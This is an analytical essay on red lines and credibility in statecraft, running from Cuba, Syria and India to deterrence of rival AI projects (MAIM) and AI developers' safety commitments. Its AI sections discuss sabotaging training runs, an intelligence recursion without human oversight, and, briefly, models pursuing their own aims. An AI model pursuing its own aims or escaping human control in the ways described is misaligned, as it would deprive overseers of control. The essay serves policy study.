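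Kennedy might have acted even if he had kept quiet in September. Congressional elections were three weeks away, and his opponents had been predicting that the Soviets would put missiles in Cuba. Yet in September at least one senior adviser, Bundy, had thought the United States could tolerate the missiles. McNamara told the group on 16 October that he saw them mainly as a domestic political problem, and pointed out that the administration had promised to act without saying how. The September statements seem to have ruled out doing nothing, but they were vague enough to let Kennedy choose the response. His choice of a blockade probably did more to keep the peace than anything he had said in September.

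Kennedy's pledge on 22 October 1962 to answer any nuclear missile fired from Cuba with full retaliation was a more rigid commitment. Sagan points out that the pledge would have put him under pressure to start an all-out nuclear war over an accidental launch, or even a false report of one.

The wording of Kennedy's September warning also affected the settlement. When officials met to draft it on 4 September, Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon said he didn't know what an offensive weapon was. On 28 October Khrushchev promised to remove "the arms which you described as offensive", and Coleman explains that American officials were unsure what this covered. It included the missiles, but the Soviets had also sent 42 Il-28 bombers, which were old and slow but could carry nuclear bombs to the southeastern United States. Kennedy had listed bombers among the banned weapons when he announced the blockade,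 so Washington could hold Moscow to that list. The two governments argued about the bombers until 20 November, when the Soviets agreed to remove them and Kennedy agreed to lift the blockade.

### Syria's chemical weapons

Barack Obama drew his best-known red line on 20 August 2012, in answer to a reporter's question. He said his calculations about the Syrian civil war would change if the United States saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He promised no particular response, and "a whole bunch" seemed to leave room for small incidents, but most people remembered only that he had drawn a red line.

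This became a problem in the spring of 2013, when American intelligence agencies concluded that Syrian government forces had used chemical weapons on a small scale. In June the White House said that between 100 and 150 people had died in these attacks and that it would give the rebels military support. A much larger attack came on 21 August, when rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus. The American government put the number of dead at 1,429, though other estimates were lower.

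Obama prepared to strike, but on 29 August the British parliament voted 285 to 272 against taking part. Two days later he said he would ask Congress for authority, and he seemed likely to lose that vote. He also began to present the commitment as shared, saying that he hadn't set the red line and that the world had done so when governments banned chemical weapons. On 9 September his secretary of state, John Kerry, told a reporter that Syria could avoid an attack by handing over its entire stockpile, but that it wouldn't. Russia took up the idea the same day, and by 14 September Washington and Moscow had agreed on a plan. The ten days or so before the expected vote were an example of the window for bargaining after a violation that Altman describes.

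Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014. Air strikes could not have removed them, and bombing the stores might have released poison over nearby towns. So the threat achieved more as compellence than as deterrence, even though Obama had very little domestic support for carrying it out.

But Syria kept or rebuilt part of its capability, and its forces also dropped chlorine, which it could lawfully possess as an ordinary industrial chemical. The Global Public Policy Institute counted 336 chemical attacks during the war through 2018, about nine in ten of them after August 2013. Most of the attacks involved chlorine, and the United States responded to hardly any of them with force. In practice, the red line had narrowed from chemical weapons in general to chemical attacks that killed many people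 at once.

In 2013, Donald Trump publicly urged Obama not to attack Syria. In April 2017, when Trump was president, a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Trump blamed the attack on Obama for drawing a red line and then doing nothing, and within three days he ordered a strike with 59 cruise missiles on the air base the attackers had used. A year later, after an attack on the town of Douma killed more than 40 people, the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites. By then the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had announced his own red line on chemical weapons.

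Later leaders were judged by Obama's remark even though they had played no part in it and one of them, Trump, had opposed enforcing it. It is hard to say how much the remark influenced Trump's decision to strike. He said that images of dying children had affected him, and he might have struck even if Obama had never set a red line. But he could present a limited strike as a success by comparing it with 2013, when Obama did not strike, and he would have been compared with Obama if he had done nothing.

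The evidence that the strikes deterred Syria is mixed. The 2017 strike on the air base did not prevent the chemical attack in Douma. Reports of chemical attacks became rare after the 2018 strikes, but the government had also just recaptured most of the besieged areas where it had used chemical weapons. In September 2019 the United States said that Syria had used chlorine again that May, but did not strike in response.

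### India's responses to terrorism

In November 2008 gunmen from Pakistan killed 166 people in Mumbai, and India did not retaliate with force. Since 2016 it has responded to three major attacks, going further each time.

| Attack | India's response | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Uri, September 2016: 19 soldiers killed | Commando raids across the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir | India announced the raids publicly |
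| Pulwama, February 2019: 40 paramilitary police killed | An air strike near Balakot | India bombed undisputed Pakistani territory for the first time since their 1971 war |
| Pahalgam, April 2025: 26 civilians killed | Strikes on nine sites, then four days of fighting | India hit targets in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province, and later Pakistani air bases |

The announcement in 2016 may have mattered more than the raids. Indian troops had reportedly crossed the Line of Control before without their government announcing it. Pakistan denied that the 2016 raids had taken place, so it didn't have to retaliate. But Indian voters now knew what their government could do after an attack, and the opposition could ask why if it did less the next time. In 2019, a raid on the same scale would have looked like the minimum response.

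In 2019 Pakistan could not deny India's air strike, and it sent aircraft across the Line of Control the next day. It shot down an Indian fighter, captured the pilot and returned him two days later. Both governments told their citizens that they had won. This made it easier to stop fighting, but each government had also presented itself as firm and would want to live up to that in the next crisis.

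After the fighting in May 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi made the practice a declared policy. In a televised speech on 12 May, he said India would answer any terrorist attack on its own terms, would not give in to nuclear blackmail, and would no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them. Officials had already told reporters that India would treat any future act of terrorism as an act of war.

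Better weapons also explain part of the escalation. India had more accurate long-range missiles in 2025 than in 2016, and Modi's supporters favoured a hard line for reasons of their own. But a standing policy adds to the danger by committing India to take the same risk repeatedly. Suppose there are five serious attacks over 20 years, and each Indian response carries a 5 per cent chance of leading to a major war. If India responds to half of the attacks, the chance of a major war over the period is about 12 per cent. If the policy makes it respond to nine in ten, the chance rises to about 21 per cent. The policy would make war less likely only if it cut the number of attacks from five to two or fewer, since with three the chance would still be about 13 per cent.

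An early test came on 10 November 2025, when a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed more than a dozen people. Two days later the Indian cabinet called it an act of terrorism by "anti-national forces", without naming Pakistan. Investigators suspected a group with links to a Pakistani militant organisation, but India did not strike Pakistan in the weeks that followed. The policy let the government decide who was responsible, so it could wait. Most of the attackers also seem to have been Indian citizens, which made the case for striking Pakistan weaker than it was after Pahalgam. If India often uses this discretion, Pakistan's generals will learn that the policy has an exception, but if it never does, a small group of militants could start a war between two nuclear powers, perhaps against the wishes of both governments.

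### Does backing down hurt credibility later?

Leaders cite reputation as a reason for keeping commitments they would rather drop. They assume that an adversary who sees them back down once will expect them to do so again. According to Sagan, scholars agree that American leaders act on this belief but disagree about whether doing so is wise.

Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that the belief is mostly wrong. He drew on psychological research finding that people tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to the other person's character, and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. Observers welcome an adversary's retreat, so they attribute it to circumstances rather than weakness.

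| What observers see | Do they like it? | How they explain it | Reputation that results |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adversary stands firm | No | Character | Resolute |
| An adversary backs down | Yes | Circumstances | None |
| An ally stands firm | Yes | Circumstances | None |
| An ally backs down | No | Character | Irresolute |

Mercer tested this in three crises before the First World War: two over Morocco, in 1905–06 and 1911, and one over Bosnia, in 1908–09. He read diplomatic records to see how officials explained other governments' actions, and found that they seldom thought an adversary irresolute because it had retreated. When Russia gave way over Bosnia, for instance, German officials could easily explain the retreat by the state of its army, which was still recovering from defeat by Japan. On this theory, a government gains little by fighting to keep its adversaries' respect, though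 it might still lose its allies' confidence by backing down.

In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion, arguing that leaders judge a threat by whether the other side has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. He tested this against the view that they judge it by past behaviour, using records of German decisions in 1938–39 and of American and British decisions in the Berlin and Cuban crises. Khrushchev had let his first Berlin deadline pass, so if Western officials judged him by past behaviour, they should have taken his next ultimatum less seriously. Press found that Khrushchev's credibility instead grew along with Soviet nuclear strength. In October 1962 American officials still expected him to answer a move against Cuba by moving against Berlin.

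The best-known evidence against Press is a speech Hitler gave to his generals in August 1939, in which he called his enemies "little worms" and said he had seen them at Munich. In the same speech, he gave military reasons for thinking that Britain and France could do little to help Poland, and Press regards these as the basis of Hitler's judgement. Both readings fit the speech, and Hitler may not have given his real reasons, since he was trying to persuade nervous generals.

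Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, criticised Mercer and Press for focusing on decisions made during crises. By the time a crisis begins, the adversary has already decided to challenge the other side, whose reputation may have influenced that decision. Officials in the crisis discuss what is new, such as troop movements, and rarely repeat what they all knew beforehand. Suppose that 100 countries have recently backed down and 100 have stood firm, and that adversaries challenge 30 of those that backed down and 15 of those that stood firm. A historian who read the records of all 45 crises might find little mention of past behaviour, although countries that backed down were twice as likely to be challenged.

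Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used statistical data on militarised disputes to compare how often countries were challenged after different outcomes. Countries that had backed down were later challenged more often than those that had stood firm, as one would expect if reputation matters. Case studies of crises alone could not have found this pattern.

The same pattern would also appear if some countries are weak in ways the data don't record. A government with a divided army may back down this year and attract another challenge next year for the same reason, even if nobody remembers the retreat. Statistical controls for military power and similar factors reduce this problem but can't remove it. The data also record how disputes ended, not whether a government broke its word. A country can back down without having made a threat, so the results are better evidence of the danger of giving way than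 of the danger of abandoning a declared red line.

The three studies can be partly reconciled. Past retreats may make a challenge more likely, while an adversary already in a crisis looks mainly at power and interests. If so, a government deciding whether to honour an old threat has reason to worry that retreating will invite future challenges, but one retreat would not make all its other promises worthless.

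Obama's critics made that broader claim when Russia seized Crimea in early 2014, six months after he had called off the strikes on Syria. Obama rejected it in interviews with Jeffrey Goldberg, published in *The Atlantic* in 2016. He pointed out that Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, when George W. Bush was president and more than 100,000 American troops were in Iraq. Bush's willingness to use force had not protected Georgia. In Press's terms, neither invasion is surprising, because Moscow cared more about Georgia and Crimea than Washington did and had troops close by. The retreat over Syria may still have made Putin somewhat more confident. Russian records might show whether it did, if his advisers discussed Syria while planning the operation in Crimea.

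## Threats of force against AI projects

Some strategists expect states to threaten each other's AI projects much as they threaten would-be invaders. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state that controlled a superintelligence, an AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, might dominate all the others, and a state that lost control of one might endanger everybody. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close to succeeding, and if every government knew this, none would try to build one.

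A rival might begin by secretly spoiling a training run, the long computation that produces a model, then escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyber operations against the Iranian and North Korean programmes. These were attempts to slow programmes already under way, so they are better evidence about sabotage than about deterrence. MAIM is also partly compellence, because companies are already working towards what rivals would forbid.

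### AI capability as a trigger

A state may never get clear evidence that a rival's AI project has crossed a red line. By contrast, Tovian soldiers are either on the island or not, and in October 1962 one flight gave Kennedy photographs of the Soviet missile sites. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A satellite can show how big a data centre is, but not whether the computers inside are being used to serve customers or to design a better model. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that civilian and military AI often work in the same way, so inspectors would have to see a state's economic and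 military secrets.

Hendrycks's suggested trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. He expects a recursion to take months and thinks rivals could detect and disrupt it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, disagrees. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that a recursion comes too late to serve as a red line, because a developer could move quickly from permitted uses, such as automated programming, to a decisive advantage. A developer could also reach that advantage gradually. AI systems already do much of the programming that goes into new ones, and their share of the research could grow a little each month without any single increase seeming to justify a war. MIRI doesn't object to threats of force as such. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium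 whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

A red line drawn earlier, at the abilities that would make a recursion possible, would also be hard to apply. Training a model to program better will probably make it better at AI research too, even if nobody intended that. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it after training, for example by giving it tools. A foreign government would have to judge the model's abilities from a distance, when even the developer may not know them.

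In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) would be too vague. But they think governments could clarify the line in talks and, if talks failed, early acts of sabotage would show a rival that it had crossed it.

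The power grid is only a partial parallel, because both governments would notice a blackout, however vague the threat meant to prevent it, while a recursion might begin without the other side knowing. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can deter even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack, but a developer that mistakes sabotage for a software fault, or can't guess the reason for it, won't learn from it where the line is.

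The threatening state also has to be able to detect a violation. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to rely on espionage at first, since security at most AI companies is lax.

False alarms weaken the assurance that a state which holds back will be left alone. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that Tovia starts a recursion. Marland's spies would detect it nine times in ten, but would also raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years when nothing had happened. True alarms would then come in 9 per cent of years and false ones in 4.5 per cent, so a third of all alarms would be false. Even if Tovia complied for ten years, there would be a 40 per cent chance of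 at least one false alarm, which would give Marland an apparent reason to attack.

MIRI would put the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which are easier to observe. This would delay some of AI's benefits. Lebovic's objection to an early nuclear line may also apply, because a government that others already treat as guilty for building data centres has less to lose by going further.

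### Whether sabotage would stop a project

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project. Developers watch a training run closely and can restart it from an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI hardware can be spread over many sites, and operators who notice an attack can turn off the power. In the war games that MIRI's essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. MIRI admits that the sample is small.

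Hendrycks and Khoja think AI development is vulnerable to disruption because the largest data centres give off too much heat to be easily put underground, and because a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. But a slower project may still be worth attempting for a state. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged.

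Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose Tovia would spend 10 points on a project that is worth 100 if it succeeds. If Marland threatens only to wreck the project, Tovia has nothing to lose but the 10 points, so it goes ahead unless sabotage cuts its chance of success below 10 per cent. Now suppose Tovia also sees a 50 per cent chance that Marland will come to dominate it, at a loss of 100, and that success would remove this danger. Success is then worth 150, and a 7 per cent chance is enough. In general, Tovia goes ahead if

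s × (V + qL) > K + P,

where s is its chance of success despite sabotage, V the value of the project, q the chance of being dominated otherwise, L the loss from that, K the cost of the project, and P the expected harm from any further punishment. If s is 30 per cent, the left side is 45, so Marland has to threaten further punishment worth more than 35. If Tovia had no fear of being dominated, anything over 20 would do.

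MIRI reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. It argues that sabotage alone probably won't deter a determined state, so MAIM would come to depend on threats against targets other than AI, and those threats are more likely to lead to war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if it didn't stop such a state. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, might choose less dangerous research methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. Protection raises K, but a state that expects to dominate the world, or to be dominated, may be willing to spend a great deal.

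Protecting AI projects also removes the milder options for stopping them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over a race, but warns that if projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja accordingly advise states not to harden their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. This advice is hard to follow for a company that also has to guard against theft.

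### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM is a deliberate reference to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after being attacked. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is a policy of preemption, not retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons.

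*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows what is missing when retaliation is impossible. In its nuclear case, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, D the harm from retaliation and I a fixed cost of acting. With I at 10 and D at 1,000, a state that is 90 per cent sure of success needs a prize worth about 122, and one that is 10 per cent sure needs 9,100. The model assumes that the winner of an AI race would dominate its rivals completely, so they could not retaliate afterwards. If that is right, they have to act before the project succeeds, when they know least about it.

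Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even very advanced AI could not reliably disarm a nuclear power, because nobody could test the plan in the real world and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its command systems off the internet. Leaders who agreed would have less reason to race or to risk a war to stop a rival. Karl Mueller notes in the same collection that leaders' beliefs matter more than the technical truth.

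In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney puts rough numbers on these doubts. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step towards it seems more likely than not.

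The wording of the proposal has also changed. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which presented it in March 2025, said that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". A later version of the paper's abstract says that states may threaten to sabotage "destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". Under the new wording, the threat comes before the act and ordinary competitors are exempt, though it leaves open which projects are destabilizing. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as a way to gain some years until states can agree on something easier to verify.

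### Promising restraint

A leading state could also try to avoid an attack by convincing its rivals that they have nothing to fear. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust such a promise. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask what might make it credible, taking the United States as the leading state. They define "trampling" as using an overwhelming advantage from AI to threaten another country's survival.

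Such a promise has to hold in a very different future. A penalty that seems large today might be trivial to a government that AI has made much richer and stronger. The government's intentions might also change, because new leaders take office or the old ones find they like having so much power.

In Patell and Guest's model, the leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival must either start a preventive war now or trust it. If domination is worth 500 points to an aggressive state and breaking a promise not to dominate would lose it 30, it will make the promise, wait until it is strong enough and then break it. The penalty has to be at least 500 points to prevent this. Giving up 30 points beforehand wouldn't show that the state is restrained either, because an aggressive state gains most from being believed. In Fearon's model of threats, by contrast, sunk costs can reveal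 resolve because a bluffer has less to gain.

Patell and Guest divide the possible mechanisms into two classes. Costly signals, of which there are four kinds, use some cost to reveal intentions or change incentives. Foreclosure guarantees would make trampling extremely difficult or impossible.

| Mechanism | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Costly signal: tying hands | A public promise to respect other countries' sovereignty | Voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary, and foreign governments may be too weak to punish it |
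| Costly signal: sunk costs | Spending resources now | An aggressive state would spend them too |
| Costly signal: instalment costs | Spending that continues whatever happens | The same |
| Costly signal: reducible costs | Keeping AI chips in a country that can seize them if the promise is broken | The chips may be worth less than domination, and an aggressive state might recover them by force |
| Foreclosure guarantee | AI systems that refuse to help with trampling, or weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack | Developers can't yet make refusals reliable, and rivals can't be sure there are no secret systems |

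A foreclosure guarantee would also have to cover any later AI that the restricted systems helped build, and any weapons that came from seemingly harmless research. Smaller steps are possible now, such as giving Congress a larger role in decisions to use force. But Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons might make rivals think such weapons are close.

They find that restraint is hard to make credible if a rival is sure that the United States will gain an overwhelming advantage and wants to use it. Making it credible might take several measures together, along with technical breakthroughs. The task is easier if the rival has doubts. Suppose a rival would lose 1,000 points if it were trampled and 300 if it fought a preventive war, so it attacks if it puts the chance of being trampled above 30 per cent. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible,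 an 80 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to trample others. The overall chance is 32 per cent. Lowering the last figure to 45 per cent reduces the overall chance to about 29 per cent, which is enough to prevent the war. If the rival were certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it first, the last figure would have to fall below 30 per cent.

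The same doubts make threats of sabotage less credible, since a government that may never be overpowered has less reason to risk a war. Promises of restraint are therefore likely to work best when MAIM would be least effective as a deterrent.

### What governments had announced by October 2026

By early October 2026, no government appears to have publicly threatened force if another country's AI reached a given level. In September, President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and China's foreign ministry called for open and inclusive AI, according to Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*. Neither statement set a limit for the other side or a consequence for crossing it.

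The more specific language came from a think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), whose *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) recommends that American policymakers rehearse a scenario in which China is close to AGI, to work out when and how they might intervene. It also warns that AGI's arrival may be neither a distinct event nor observable. The headline of TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* attributes the idea to a former Obama administration official, Jacob Stokes, but the passages quoted in the article present cyberattacks as less likely to provoke large-scale retaliation and call bombing the most dangerous option. A foreign official who saw only the headline could mistake one analyst's list of options for an American warning.

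TechRadar also mentions that Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centres and disrupted American military systems. Such an attack shows that data centres are vulnerable, but it isn't a declared limit on what a rival's AI may do. Governments may also have gone further in secret than they have in public. CNAS notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Either side could use that channel to deliver a private warning.

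## Red lines announced by AI developers

When an AI developer announces a red line, it usually limits its own conduct and doesn't threaten force, whereas a state's red line limits what someone else may do. For example, a developer might promise not to train or release a model with some dangerous ability until it has certain safeguards. Such a promise is an assurance, meant to persuade the public that the developer won't endanger them and to persuade rivals that they can slow down without falling behind.

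War may follow if Tovia ignores Marland's threat, but a faster race is more likely if rivals don't believe a developer's promise. In such a race, each company trains its next model sooner and tests it less because it expects the others to do the same.

### Who could punish a breach

A president who breaks a promise may lose support at home, though researchers dispute how much. A company answers to its staff, customers, investors, regulators and courts, who do not all want it to keep the same promises.

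Staff are the best informed, and skilled researchers can easily find other jobs. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a procedure for employees to report breaches of its safety policy, and in 2026 it added a way for them to ask informally about possible violations. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a developer that drops a popular promise could lose recruits to rivals.

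Customers can leave too, but most can't see how a company trains its models. Investors may even punish a company for keeping its word. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev, reports that Anthropic's prospectus had warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. When Amodei announced a delay in training on 30 November, the shares rose by about 7 per cent. The post points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

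Regulators and courts can enforce a promise only if some law covers it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can still move its red lines without penalty if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons for the change. The framework covered by the law may also differ from the policy that the public knows. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its better-known scaling policy.

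### The record up to November 2026

| Line | Trigger | Conditions | Who could check | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause (2023 to February 2026) | A model needs safeguards that Anthropic doesn't have | Anthropic could revise the policy, particularly if rivals made no similar promise | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic withdrew it |
| OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks | A model can break into well-defended systems without human help | Work may go on once OpenAI has adequate safeguards | Mainly OpenAI | Partly: OpenAI interrupted some work, then released the model with restrictions |
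| Anthropic's two military exceptions | Use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons | None concerning rivals | Anthropic can check its contracts, but sees little of classified use | Yes, when the Pentagon challenged them |
| Anthropic's training delay | None | Lasts at least six weeks, until Anthropic is satisfied with its safeguards | Anthropic | Still running |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier | Safety research is exempt | Anthropic, and perhaps evaluators working inside it | Too new to judge |
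| OpenAI's limits on superintelligence | A model reaches a capability threshold, not yet set | Depends on standards shared by developers | OpenAI has named nobody | There is no limit to cross yet |

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, from May 2025, calls the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

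On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped this promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the industry-wide recommendations. It promises to follow them only where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

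Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause dangerous AI development because, it argues, the total risk depends on every developer. If the careful ones paused, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic also says that this situation "has not yet arisen", so the promise had not been tested when Anthropic withdrew it.

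Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. Crossing the threshold would have required a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own aims, rather than an automatic pause. The timing shows that the company's promises were no longer about a distant future, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the policy to escape the old rules.

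Anthropic's current threshold for automated research is met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate, for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic compares the new rate with two rates that assume little help from AI: the rate it would expect, and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models. If the effective scale of training normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years' growth into one and multiply the scale by 81.

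METR, an independent research group, reported in late 2026 that Anthropic's systems were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping to develop them, according to Business Standard. That sounds close to the second test, but the year-earlier rate may not be Anthropic's baseline, and performance on well-defined tasks is not the same as overall capability. Honest observers could disagree about whether a model had crossed the line, and Anthropic makes the official judgement. The company's plans for this threshold include new security research, logs of all critical development work and a published report with outside review. These measures give critics more to examine, but they restrain the company less than a promise to stop would.

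Critics and defenders disagreed about whether the old pledge had ever been firm. Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and pushed for the change, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. He conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and blamed Anthropic for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that if the promise had depended on rivals all along, the policy could have said so. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the company was giving up hard commitments, but preferred that it withdraw them openly rather than quietly break them later.

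### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels, and "Critical" is the highest. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI said it would halt development of such a model until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protection.

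On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical cyber level, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Later that month it said it had also stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI reserved the model's full abilities for a small group of testers.

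OpenAI had promised to halt only until it had safeguards, so releasing a model at the Critical level did not necessarily break that promise. The threshold also led to real delays and restrictions. But OpenAI wrote the standard, tested the model against it and decided when to proceed. "Critical" did not mean that no company would release a model at that level, and the next developer to reach such a level can point to Astra as a precedent.

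### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic let the American military use Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. These two limits are closer to a state's red line because they restrict another party. The company could respond to a breach by withdrawing its service.

The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the 27th to agree, and officials threatened to declare it a risk to the military's supply chain. This public attempt at compellence failed when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before the deadline. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation, which could also cost the company business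 with military contractors.

Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington left a designation made under a separate law in effect while it considered the case. Neither ruling was a final judgment.

Anthropic had therefore given up its pledge to pause and refused to give up its military limits within the same week. One difference is that a pause achieves little if rivals continue, whereas a company that objects to helping with surveillance can still refuse when a competitor agrees. The military limits also named particular uses, so Anthropic couldn't easily have accepted the Pentagon's wording and claimed to have kept those limits.

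Keeping to its red line brought Anthropic some reward as well as punishment. Its Claude app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart in the following days, so some customers evidently cared. But OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night the deadline passed, and said it contained similar protections. Outsiders can't see how OpenAI's terms work in practice, so they can't tell whether Anthropic's refusal changed what the military does with AI.

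### The announcements of 30 November

On 30 November 2026 Amodei said Anthropic would postpone the main training of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. He said the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions), and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

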